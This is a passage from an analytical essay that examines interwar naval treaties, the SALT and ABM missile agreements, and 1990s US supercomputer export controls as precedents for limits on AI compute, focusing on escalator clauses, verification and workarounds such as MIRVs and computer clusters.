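France and Italy did not accept the 1930 totals for smaller ships, so the three countries that did included an escalator clause, a rule that lets parties exceed a limit in response to someone else's building. Under Article 21, a party that thought new construction by an outside country threatened its security could increase its own tonnage after announcing the increase and giving its reasons. The other two parties could then make proportionate increases. *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States* (Office of the Historian) lists 1936 correspondence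 about tonnage that the three countries kept under this article and a related one.

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Treaty, and walked out of the next London conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan that March. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, set no national totals and limited only the types and sizes of ships, the opposite of the approach Huntington later preferred. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for battleships and lowered the limit for carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000. Each country had to announce its building programme every year and send details of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

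The new treaty also lowered the maximum battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but only if all five Washington powers agreed by 1 April 1937. Otherwise the limit would return to 16. Britain had proposed the smaller gun largely to save money, according to Navy General Board, a website on naval history. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on the same subject, explains the proposal on technical grounds, saying the British did not believe a balanced 35,000-ton design could combine 16-inch guns with the speed a battleship now needed. The need for faster ships had thus made the old size limit somewhat harder to work within, and Britain responded by proposing a tighter limit on guns.

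In 1937 the British government planned to ask Tokyo to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns and to warn that forcing others to escalate would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns before knowing whether anyone else would keep to the limit, and all five battleships of the *King George V* class carried them. The American battleships *North Carolina* and *Washington*, completed in 1941, carried 16-inch guns.

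Article 25 of the 1936 treaty similarly allowed departures from the size limits. If an outside country authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, any party could give notice that it intended to exceed the limits. The parties would then consult, and after three months each could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise.

Britain, France and the United States used this clause in 1938. Time reported that they had heard Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and had asked whether it was true. On 12 February Japan declined to answer. In its reply, quoted in a chronology on ibiblio, Japan argued that exchanging information about ships would not contribute to fair disarmament "in the absence of quantitative limitation". *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from that April on Papers Past, gives a more practical reason, saying that Japan considered secrecy indispensable to a country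 with a weaker navy.

The Western governments did not know what Japan was building. In a telegram of 8 March, published by the Office of the Historian (1938), the American Secretary of State conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" to support using Article 25, the escalator clause. He wanted to invoke it anyway, with no new upper limit on size. Britain wanted a low limit. On 30 June the two countries and France settled on 45,000 tons, which the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, described in Hansard (1938) as the lowest figure they could agree on. Britain announced that for the time being it would build nothing over 40,000 tons. Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy accepted the new limit in December, as UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records.

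The rumoured figure was far too low. Japan began *Yamato*, the first of its new battleships, in November 1937. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, far exceeding even the revised ceiling it had prompted.

Even so, the parties agreed on a new limit quickly, within about three months of the British notice, when a battleship took around four years to build. Three months would be much longer relative to the pace of AI, where a model seldom leads for that long.

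The naval escalator clauses could also only loosen the limits, by letting parties build more when another country did. That is easy to arrange because a country that feels threatened will build more anyway. A compute ceiling would have to come down. The closest naval equivalent was the cut to 14-inch guns, which needed everyone's consent and failed because one country refused.

### Technology or politics

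Japan ended the system by withdrawing, mainly for political reasons. Its naval planners believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war against the United States, but the Washington ratio allowed them only 60 percent. *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (Libertarian Institute) describes the resulting split in the Japanese navy. A Treaty Faction thought Japan could not get more than 60 percent and would lose an open arms race, while a Fleet Faction wanted to renounce the treaties.

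The 1930 limits gave Japan almost 70 percent of the American total for cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but only 60 percent again in large cruisers, the most important ships after battleships. The government of Hamaguchi Osachi had made the treaty central to its foreign policy and its efforts to control spending. *London Naval Conference* (National Diet Library) documents the protests against the conference in Japan. Because navies had shifted their competition into cruisers, the powers had to negotiate new ratios, which revived the quarrel over Japan's share.

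Japan gave notice of termination two years before the Washington Treaty could expire. The size limit was still usable, and the other powers wanted to keep it. They later offered Japan a treaty without national totals, which it also rejected. Japan objected to its rank among the naval powers, so a better formula for tonnage would not have solved the problem.

Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that comes with a settlement of the underlying political conflict from arms control that only sets technical limits. She argues that Cold War theorists neglected the political kind because they looked almost entirely at the superpowers and nuclear weapons. The Washington agreements were of the political kind. Alongside the naval limits, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's possessions in the Pacific and to consult in disputes. All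 but France also agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made it easier for Japan to accept a smaller fleet. The 1936 treaty dealt with guns, tonnage and notices, and did not settle any political conflict between Japan and its rivals.

Historians disagree about whether the limits were worth having while they lasted. Many earlier writers thought the Washington Treaty had badly damaged one or another of its signatories. The naval historian John Jordan disagrees, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *Warships After Washington*, because the treaty set a stable ratio among the fleets and so avoided a race. The critics' best evidence comes from Britain. When war began in 1939, nearly all of its battleships dated from the First World War or earlier, and two of its major shipbuilders, Armstrong and Beardmore, had closed yards for lack of work. Old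 ships were a smaller handicap while rivals' ships were ageing too, but the loss of the yards made it harder to rebuild after the limits ended.

Aircraft eventually made the battleship limits irrelevant. Japanese planes sank *Prince of Wales*, one of the new battleships with 14-inch guns, in December 1941, and American planes sank *Yamato* in April 1945. The treaties had ended years earlier, but if they had survived into the 1940s, they would have limited a weapon that no longer decided wars at sea.

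## Missile limits in SALT and the ABM Treaty

The naval powers capped battleships and competed in cruisers and aircraft instead. Similarly, after the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, they competed in how many warheads each missile carried. Engineers had found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so both countries could multiply their warheads without building another launcher.

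The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The talks dealt with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and similar missiles on submarines. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited the missiles themselves for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty.

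### The launcher freeze

Under the Interim Agreement, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, neither side could start building fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a country could add submarine launchers only by giving up older launchers, and could modernise its launchers only within set dimensions.

Negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them. A land launcher is usually a silo, a reinforced shaft that takes many months to dig, and a submarine's launch tubes are visible while the submarine is being built. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the agreement did not limit multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, the warheads that one missile releases in turn towards separate targets.

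| | US, 1972 | US, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,398 |
| Submarine launchers | 656 | 656 | 740 | 950 |
| Total missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,348 |
| Strategic warheads | about 5,700 | about 9,200 | about 2,500 | about 5,000 |

The 1972 launcher figures include Soviet launchers still under construction. The 1979 figures come from the count the two governments exchanged when they signed SALT II. The warhead figures are American estimates and include weapons on bombers.

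American officials knew in advance that MIRVs would add warheads without any new launchers. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes from the month of the signing, MIRVs would take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100. Eventually 550 Minutemen carried three warheads each and 450 carried one. The larger increase was in submarine missiles. Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, a study for the National War College, attributed most of the growth up to then to the Poseidon submarine missile, which he assumed carried ten warheads. By 1979 the United States had 496 submarine launchers for missiles with MIRVs, enough for almost 5,000 warheads at ten per missile.

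Jennings also reported that in 1970, before the freeze, American scientists had forecast that MIRVs would give the United States 10,264 separately targetable weapons and the Soviet Union 6,295. The totals for 1979 were well on the way to those figures, which suggests that the freeze did little to slow either country's MIRV programme.

The number of warheads on missiles is the number of launchers multiplied by the average number of warheads on each, just as effective compute is operations multiplied by efficiency. A cap on launchers or operations limits the total only while warheads per launcher or efficiency stays the same. Warheads per launcher changed much more slowly than AI efficiency does. Between 1972 and 1979, the American warhead total grew by about 7 percent a year and the Soviet total by about 10 percent, whereas by even the low estimates, the compute needed for a given AI capability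 falls about threefold a year.

### Why the negotiators left MIRVs out

The United States had two military reasons to want MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building more launchers. Missiles with several warheads also threatened the few missile defences the Soviets had, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in 1968 and deploying them in 1970.

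In the spring of 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) on terms that suited its own side. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment, but it required inspections at Soviet missile sites, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. Neither side accepted the other's terms.

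A ban on flight tests alone would have been easier to check, because radars and ships could track the tests. But it would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a working MIRV system and left the United States with one. The American lead was short. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and deployed them from about 1975, on missiles that could carry much heavier payloads than American ones.

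MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. An attacker with one warhead per missile uses two missiles to destroy one, but with ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five with one. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for its largest missile, the SS-18, which carried up to ten warheads, so it could aim nearly three warheads at every American silo with SS-18s alone. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American negotiations, told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of MIRVs.

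### SALT II counts warheads and defines a new missile

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna in June 1979. The text, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Up to 1,200 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and up to 820 of those launchers could be for ICBMs.

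To limit warheads without looking inside missiles, the negotiators relied on flight tests. No existing type of ICBM was allowed to carry more warheads than the most it had carried in a test before 1 May 1979. The limit was four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States had deployed it with three and promised to keep it at three. If a country had tested a type of launcher with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as having them, whatever was inside.

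The drafters also tried to stop either side from practising for a larger load. During a test, a missile was not allowed to make more release manoeuvres than its permitted number of warheads, even if it released nothing. They set minimum weights for warheads as well, since lighter ones would let a missile carry more.

These rules limited warheads per missile fairly tightly but left the totals high. A country that put ten warheads on each of its 820 permitted land-based MIRV launchers would have had 8,200 on those missiles alone. At signing, the United States had 1,046 MIRV launchers and the Soviet Union had 752, so both could add more.

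SALT II also allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a light one. Under an agreed statement, a missile counted as new if it differed from an existing type in its number of stages or type of propellant, or by more than 5 percent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

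The list left out accuracy and explosive power. Engineers could therefore fit a much better guidance system to an old missile without it counting as a new type, even though accuracy largely determines whether a warhead can destroy a silo. An AI agreement that identified new models by parameter count would have the same gap, because post-training can improve a model without adding parameters.

In 1983 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25, having already used the one new type it was allowed on another missile. It described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States replied that the SS-25 was a second new type because its throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater than the SS-13's. The comparison depended on what was included in the SS-13's throw-weight, and the two governments never agreed on that.

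The line between light and heavy missiles had caused a similar problem. The Interim Agreement barred either side from converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but did not define "heavy". The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, a much larger missile than its predecessor, into light launchers. SALT II defined a heavy ICBM as one that exceeded the heaviest light ICBM deployed when the treaty was signed. An agreed statement identified that missile as the SS-19, so the SS-19 itself counted as light.

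The 1972 agreement's limit on silo size was also vague. It allowed silo dimensions to grow by 10 to 15 percent, without making clear whether that meant width, depth or both. A 15 percent increase in both would raise a silo's volume by about 52 percent, since 1.15³ is about 1.52. SALT II capped the increase in volume at 32 percent, which is the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider without making it deeper.

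These repairs came seven years after the freeze, and SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments mostly kept to the treaty anyway until 1986, when the United States stopped observing it. In September 1990, each side had more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the counting rules of the later START treaty.

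### A treaty that anticipated new technology

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because each government feared that the other might strike first and then use a defence to stop the weakened retaliation. A defence also gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site, and the United States mothballed its site in 1975 because it was too expensive, according to *SALT Treaties*.

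The ABM Treaty defines the systems it limits by their function. Article II, in the Federation of American Scientists' text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, covers any system meant to stop long-range missiles, or parts of them, in flight. It describes such systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles.

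Agreed Statement D dealt with inventions such as lasers. The text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If someone created such a system, specific limits on it "would be subject to discussion" in a joint commission and to agreement through the treaty's amendment procedure.

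If the two sides discussed a new ABM technology and failed to agree, the treaty would not permit its deployment, according to the Department of State's (1972) letter sending the treaty to Nixon. Article III banned all ABM systems except the ones it listed, and it listed only interceptors, launchers and radars. A new technology was therefore forbidden until both governments agreed to allow it. The Interim Agreement, by contrast, allowed anything the negotiators had not mentioned, including MIRVs.

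### The dispute over Star Wars

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a national defence against missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which its critics called Star Wars. It included research on lasers and other weapons in space. Under the original reading of the treaty, the United States could do the research but not develop or test a space-based system.

In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading. On this view, the words "currently consisting of" limited the treaty's definition, and so Article V's ban on testing, to the technology of 1972. Statement D was then the only rule for newer systems, and it mentions deployment but not development or testing. Supporters of this reading argued that Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty already covered future systems. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* added that the text was at best ambiguous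 and that American officials had spoken imprecisely about it in 1972.

Critics answered that "currently" naturally introduces examples, so the definition can include later technologies. Statement D's stated purpose is also to ensure that the parties keep their duty not to deploy systems other than those in Article III. That duty must already cover new technologies, or the statement could not help to enforce it. Article V makes no exception for new technologies. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating and ratification records and concluded in 1987 that they did not support the broad reading.

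The text fits the original reading better, but the Department of State's letter discusses future systems only in terms of deployment, which left some room for argument about testing. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was correct but kept its programme within the original one, and Congress restricted funds for tests that went further. The Clinton administration returned to the original reading in 1993. Statement D did not settle the question by itself, but it gave opponents of the tests a legal argument that nobody had against MIRVs.

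### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body of American and Soviet officials. The Commission, set up in December 1972, met in private at least twice a year. It discussed suspected violations, agreed on procedures for destroying excess weapons and considered how "possible changes in the strategic situation" affected the treaty. SALT II gave it the same tasks and made it responsible for the count of each side's weapons.

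It worked well on small matters. According to the introduction to the Federation of American Scientists' text, whenever the United States raised a concern about the 1972 agreements, the Soviet Union either stopped the activity or gave enough information to resolve the concern. The introduction reads like an American government account, and its claim fits the 1970s better than the 1980s.

In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. Article VI of the ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to guide a missile defence. The Soviet Union said that it had built the radar to track objects in space, and an agreed statement exempted radars for that purpose from the treaty's limit on radar power. The Standing Consultative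 Commission could not resolve the matter, and the Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989. An exemption based on purpose is hard to police when the same equipment can serve both exempt and restricted purposes, and many data centres can both train AI models and run them.

The Commission also had no power to change the treaty. It could discuss amendments, but even technical ones took effect only through the same ratification procedure as the treaty itself. When it reviewed the treaty in 1977, it found no need for amendments.

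By 1993 the two sides needed to distinguish defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range ones, which it did not. They agreed on how to do this in 1997. Under the terms published in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), they could test the faster interceptors for shorter-range missiles only against targets with speeds of up to 5 kilometres a second and ranges of up to 3,500 kilometres. The terms also banned space-based interceptors for this purpose and repeated the phrase "other physical principles". The Acronym Institute records that the agreements still needed ratification or approval. They never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

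Taking four years to agree on a definition was tolerable when a missile defence took a decade or more to build. At AI's recent pace, the leading model would change several times between the Commission's ordinary sessions.

### Proposals to limit technology itself

The spread of MIRVs led analysts in the 1970s to ask whether governments could limit improvements in weapons directly. Gessert and Cover (1976) studied this question in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They wrote about tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons, but their tests apply more widely. They argued that a limit is feasible only if nothing outside it can do the same job, governments can control the activity, outsiders can detect violations in time, and the other parties have a way to respond.

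They thought limits on research and military budgets were the least feasible. Research is hard to observe, and governments see it as insurance against surprise. A budget limit could make things worse, since each side would concentrate its spending on fewer projects without knowing which ones its rival had chosen. They thought the first stage of testing was the earliest practical point to limit a major breakthrough. MIRVs fit this advice because their flight tests were visible, while their later deployment inside missiles was not. AI training has no equally visible stage, since a developer can train and test a model inside a building.

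Gessert and Cover also thought that a country with a technical lead had to consider whether it would soon lose that lead anyway. If so, it would give up less by accepting a ban. The history of MIRVs supports this view, since the United States refused to give up an advantage that lasted about five years.

In 1978, Christoph Bertram, director of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, argued in *Arms Control and Technological Change* that agreements should restrict military missions instead of weapons. A ban on a mission covers any new method engineers invent for carrying it out, so it doesn't go out of date as a list of weapons does. The ABM Treaty comes close to this idea, because it forbids defending a whole country against missiles by any means.

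But one weapon may serve several missions, and inspectors can observe equipment more easily than intentions. An anti-aircraft missile might also intercept an incoming warhead, so the ABM Treaty banned "testing in an ABM mode". The United States then had to explain the phrase, and did so by referring to the altitude of a test and the path of the target. By 1997 the definition included speeds and ranges. A limit on missions still needs technical measurements, which can go out of date, but the ban remains in place while the parties revise them. For AI, the equivalent is a ban on a dangerous use or ability, with tests to define it.

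Jennings was more pessimistic about such agreements. He tested Huntington's claim that races in quality are safer than races in numbers. He counted a race as quantitative if arms grew by at least 5 percent a year for three years and the rival responded, and as qualitative if new kinds of weapon replaced old ones about every five years. By these definitions, he found an intense quantitative race around 1949–53 and perhaps a milder one in 1961–68. He also counted six revolutionary changes in strategic weapons in 28 years, and concluded that the race had become mainly qualitative as relations grew more stable.

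He called this qualified support for Huntington, since fear of nuclear retaliation and the quarrel with China could also explain the Soviet Union's caution. His definitions also fit MIRVs poorly, because this improvement in missile quality increased the number of warheads. He wrote that the quantitative race seemed to have stopped "except in numbers of deliverable nuclear warheads", a large exception, and he treated the extra warheads as mainly a qualitative change because they made older missiles obsolete.

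Jennings expected agreements to fail to limit qualitative competition because they are hard to verify and cannot include weapons that nobody has foreseen. Statement D partly addressed the second problem by describing the function that unknown weapons would serve.

### Was SALT worth having?

Supporters of SALT value it most for predictability. Before 1972, American planners had watched the Soviet launcher count rise every year without knowing where it would stop. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* stressed that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, so it gave up little in a freeze that halted a still-growing Soviet programme. The notes conceded that the Soviet Union might not have planned to build more. If so, the freeze restrained very little, but it still gave the Americans a firm figure to plan around.

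The limit on defences is the stronger part of the case. The ABM Treaty allowed each side at most 200 interceptors, later 100, so neither country needed thousands of extra warheads to be sure of getting through. The limit should also have removed one of the main American reasons for MIRVs, yet deployment continued. Critics could fairly conclude that governments that had already paid for a weapon would find another reason to keep it.

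Critics also argue that the freeze protected the Soviet Union's lead in large missiles just as MIRVs were about to make size more valuable. SALT II then set its limits on launchers for MIRVed missiles above what either side had, although its overall ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers would have made the Soviet Union give up some. In these critics' view, the agreements officially approved forces that both governments wanted anyway and made the public think the race was slowing.

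American negotiators had tried to guard against this. In May 1972 their chief delegate said that the United States would have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. It could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but that would have removed the limits on Soviet defences without reducing the number of Soviet warheads.

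## American export limits on fast computers

The missile agreements counted launchers, so both countries put more warheads on each one. The United States met a similar problem in the 1990s when it limited exports of fast computers, because a buyer who could not get one fast machine could link many slower ones together. These export rules are the closest precedent for an AI limit stated in computing power. They were American law, not a treaty, although the United States coordinated them with Japan and other allies. For most destinations, an exporter needed a licence for computers above a certain speed, and the government could refuse it.

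Presidents revised the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002 and raised it almost a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002) by the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO, which audited the government for Congress, reviewed every change from 1996 on and found each time that officials had not justified the new limit.

### Speed limits and country tiers

From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A computer rated at 28,000 MTOPS could in theory perform 28 billion operations a second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the rating depended heavily on processor clock speed, not on how the machine performed on a real task.

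Unlike training compute, MTOPS measures speed. A slower computer can often finish the same calculation by running longer, so a speed limit mainly delays someone designing a weapon. It does more to restrict uses on the battlefield, where a late answer may be worthless.

From January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 1 was mainly Western Europe and Japan, and exporters needed no licence to sell there. Tier 2 covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and buyers there with links to the military or to weapons of mass destruction faced a lower limit. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing. Its limit was still 6 MTOPS in 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

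The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence.

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers | Basis for the tier 3 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 1,500 for most exports | 1,500 for most exports | 1,500 for most exports | Earlier general level |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Computers expected to be common by 1997 (civilian level only) |
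| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Machines with four or eight Intel chips, expected by mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Manufacturers' forecasts of their next chips |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | An eight-chip machine expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 | 85,000 | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 | 190,000 | 32-chip servers expected in early 2002 |

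Nearly all of these levels are based on forecasts. In *Export Controls*, testimony to the Senate on GAO's behalf, Johnson (2000) criticised officials for relying on what manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce instead of on actual sales.

From August 2000 to January 2002 the tier 3 limit rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of about 6.8 in 17 months, or nearly fourfold a year. Before that, the civilian limit had stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and the first revision raised it by a factor of less than 1.8. The later rise was larger partly because chips got faster and partly because officials compared the limit with systems that had more chips. In August 2000 they set it just above an ordinary eight-chip machine. Five months later they looked at linked computers, and a year after that at servers with 32 chips.

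Congress had added a second, lower threshold in November 1997. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and if any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (Westin 2001) reports that exporters sent 3,764 complete notifications up to September 2000, and that Commerce asked for a licence application in 204 cases. Commerce approved 39 of those, all with conditions, denied 12, and returned the other 153 without approval, some because of concerns about the buyer and some because the paperwork was incomplete. The lower threshold therefore let most sales go ahead within days and still allowed officials to stop some they did not want.

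Under the same law, a new notification level could not take effect until 180 days after the President reported it to Congress. The 28,000 level announced in August 2000 took effect at the end of February 2001. Congress had meanwhile cut the wait to 60 days, and the next level, 85,000, replaced the 28,000 level on 20 March, about three weeks after it took effect.

### A lower bound and an upper bound

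The 1996 limits drew heavily on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. It proposed that a limit on computer speed makes sense only if it falls between two bounds. The lower bound is the speed below which computers are too common and too easy to move for any government to control, so a limit set below it burdens exporters without keeping computers from anyone. The upper bound is the speed that important military uses require, and a limit set above it allows the sales it is meant to prevent.

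GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists the six factors the study used to judge the lower bound: a computer's power, its size, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers resold it, and the price of the cheapest version. The researchers assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years of open sale, because by then the first buyers were replacing their machines and the maker no longer knew where the old ones went.

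The lower bound was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American military uses ran on computers of about 7,000 MTOPS or of 10,000 and above. This left a narrow gap, with the civilian limit of 7,000 at its lower edge. The military limit of 2,000 was well below the lower bound, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. By October 1999, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), single chips from Motorola and AMD exceeded 2,000 MTOPS.

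Once the lower bound (the speed of widely available computers) passes the upper bound (the speed of computers with military uses), no limit meets both conditions. Johnson cited a computer of 21,000 MTOPS that American engineers had used to design submarines. By August 2000, officials expected eight-chip machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. A limit of 20,000 would have covered the submarine computer, but also thousands of ordinary machines that nobody could track. A limit of 28,000 was easier to enforce, but it let the submarine computer through.

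The limit lost its purpose gradually because military uses differ in the most computing power they need. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), listed 194 military uses and the computers that ran them. GAO counted 172 that ran at or below 28,000 MTOPS. When the limit was 85,000 MTOPS, only four uses remained above it. At 190,000, the permitted machines could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The limit still protected some military uses after each revision, but fewer than before.

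Some of the upper bounds may also have been too high, because the list recorded the computers that American engineers had used, which were not necessarily the slowest that could do the work. Defense officials told GAO that engineers use the most powerful computer they have. If so, the gap had closed earlier.

How much a faster computer helped a nuclear weapons programme also depended on the country buying it. A 1998 Energy Department study, which GAO summarises, found that a country building its first simple nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests of May 1998, because they now had test data for their calculations. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests and left simulation as the main way to check a design. Three years later, when the export limit for China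 was already 85,000 MTOPS, the department concluded that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers.

An upper bound for AI has the same difficulties. Researchers can say how much compute developers used to train a model with a dangerous ability, but not how little would have been enough.

### The missing justifications

The November 1997 law that created the notification rule also required the President to justify each new level to Congress. The President had to report to what extent other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, identify all potential military uses of those computers, and assess how those uses would affect American security.

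GAO never found a report that met all three requirements. The July 1999 report covered supply and military uses but discussed the country's need for a strong computer industry instead of assessing security. The 2000 reports mentioned only 22 of the 172 listed military uses below the new limit, although the officials who wrote them had the full list. The January 2001 report again gave selected examples and did not say what China or Russia could do with the faster machines.

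The report behind the rise to 190,000 MTOPS was the easiest to check because it predicted that ten named companies would sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten. In May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments of these servers in the first quarter. Industry representatives had told defence officials that the market would be flooded. Commerce had accepted this without a formal study of foreign supply, which senior officials said they lacked the resources to do.

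Officials justified each new level mainly by saying that computers below it were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term. The 1995 study was hardly more precise, since it suggested that computers might become too numerous to track at anything from 200 units to several thousand. In 1999 the Defense Department told GAO that manufacturers would make four-chip and eight-chip systems in the millions, but an industry study the department had used forecast about 550,000 four-chip systems in 2000 and fewer than 200,000 eight-chip systems. GAO recommended that Commerce define both terms in writing, and Commerce answered that they required judgment.

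The claim of wide availability was also partly circular. American companies dominated the market, and their main foreign competitors were in Japan, which had its own export controls. Computers and chips were common abroad largely because the United States allowed companies to sell them there. When a limit is based on availability, raising it can therefore lead to further increases.

Officials had a reasonable answer to some of this. They saw foreign supply as a Cold War test that made little sense when companies made and sold computers all over the world. According to *High Performance Computers*, the government's own rule was to set the limit just above what risky buyers could already get from non-American sources. Under that rule, the military uses below the limit hardly matter, because those buyers can carry them out anyway. Defense officials doubted that anyone could compile the complete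 list of uses the law demanded. They also thought the greater danger was that American firms would lose sales, fall behind, and leave the armed forces with worse computers.

The figures only modestly support that last argument. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 6 percent of American exports of these computers went to tier 3 countries. In 2001, exporters applied for 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved all but one. The licensing requirement was holding up few sales when the government more than doubled the limit in January 2002.

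Checks after delivery were another weak point. American officials could visit a buyer to confirm that a computer was still there, but they rarely learned what it was calculating. An owner can easily hide a computer's use, and discovering it would take experts and access to the computer's internal records. The Chinese government decided when visits could take place, and by 2002 more than 700 were overdue.

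### How clusters defeated the measure

The limit applied to each computer separately. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on parts of a large problem. Each computer could be slow enough to need no licence, even if the cluster as a whole was faster than any machine that could be exported without one.

By 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department knew of clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, confirmed the figure in February 2000. The export limit announced that August was 28,000 MTOPS. In December, GAO concluded that limits on individual machines were ineffective. One Indian computing centre was advertising its own clusters even though the Commerce Department had listed it as a buyer that might divert equipment to weapons programmes.

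Livermore's analysts found that clusters of ordinary parts performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Buyers could make up for even a large loss of efficiency by adding machines. If a cluster delivers a third of its combined rating, thirty machines rated at 7,000 MTOPS each can do the work of one 70,000 MTOPS computer. In 1996, a civilian buyer in China could import each of those thirty machines without a licence.

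Adding up the MTOPS of the machines in a cluster would not have fixed this. The rating left out how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory and how quickly machines could exchange results, which largely determine how well a cluster works. Experts who met in 1997 found that even a single system's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

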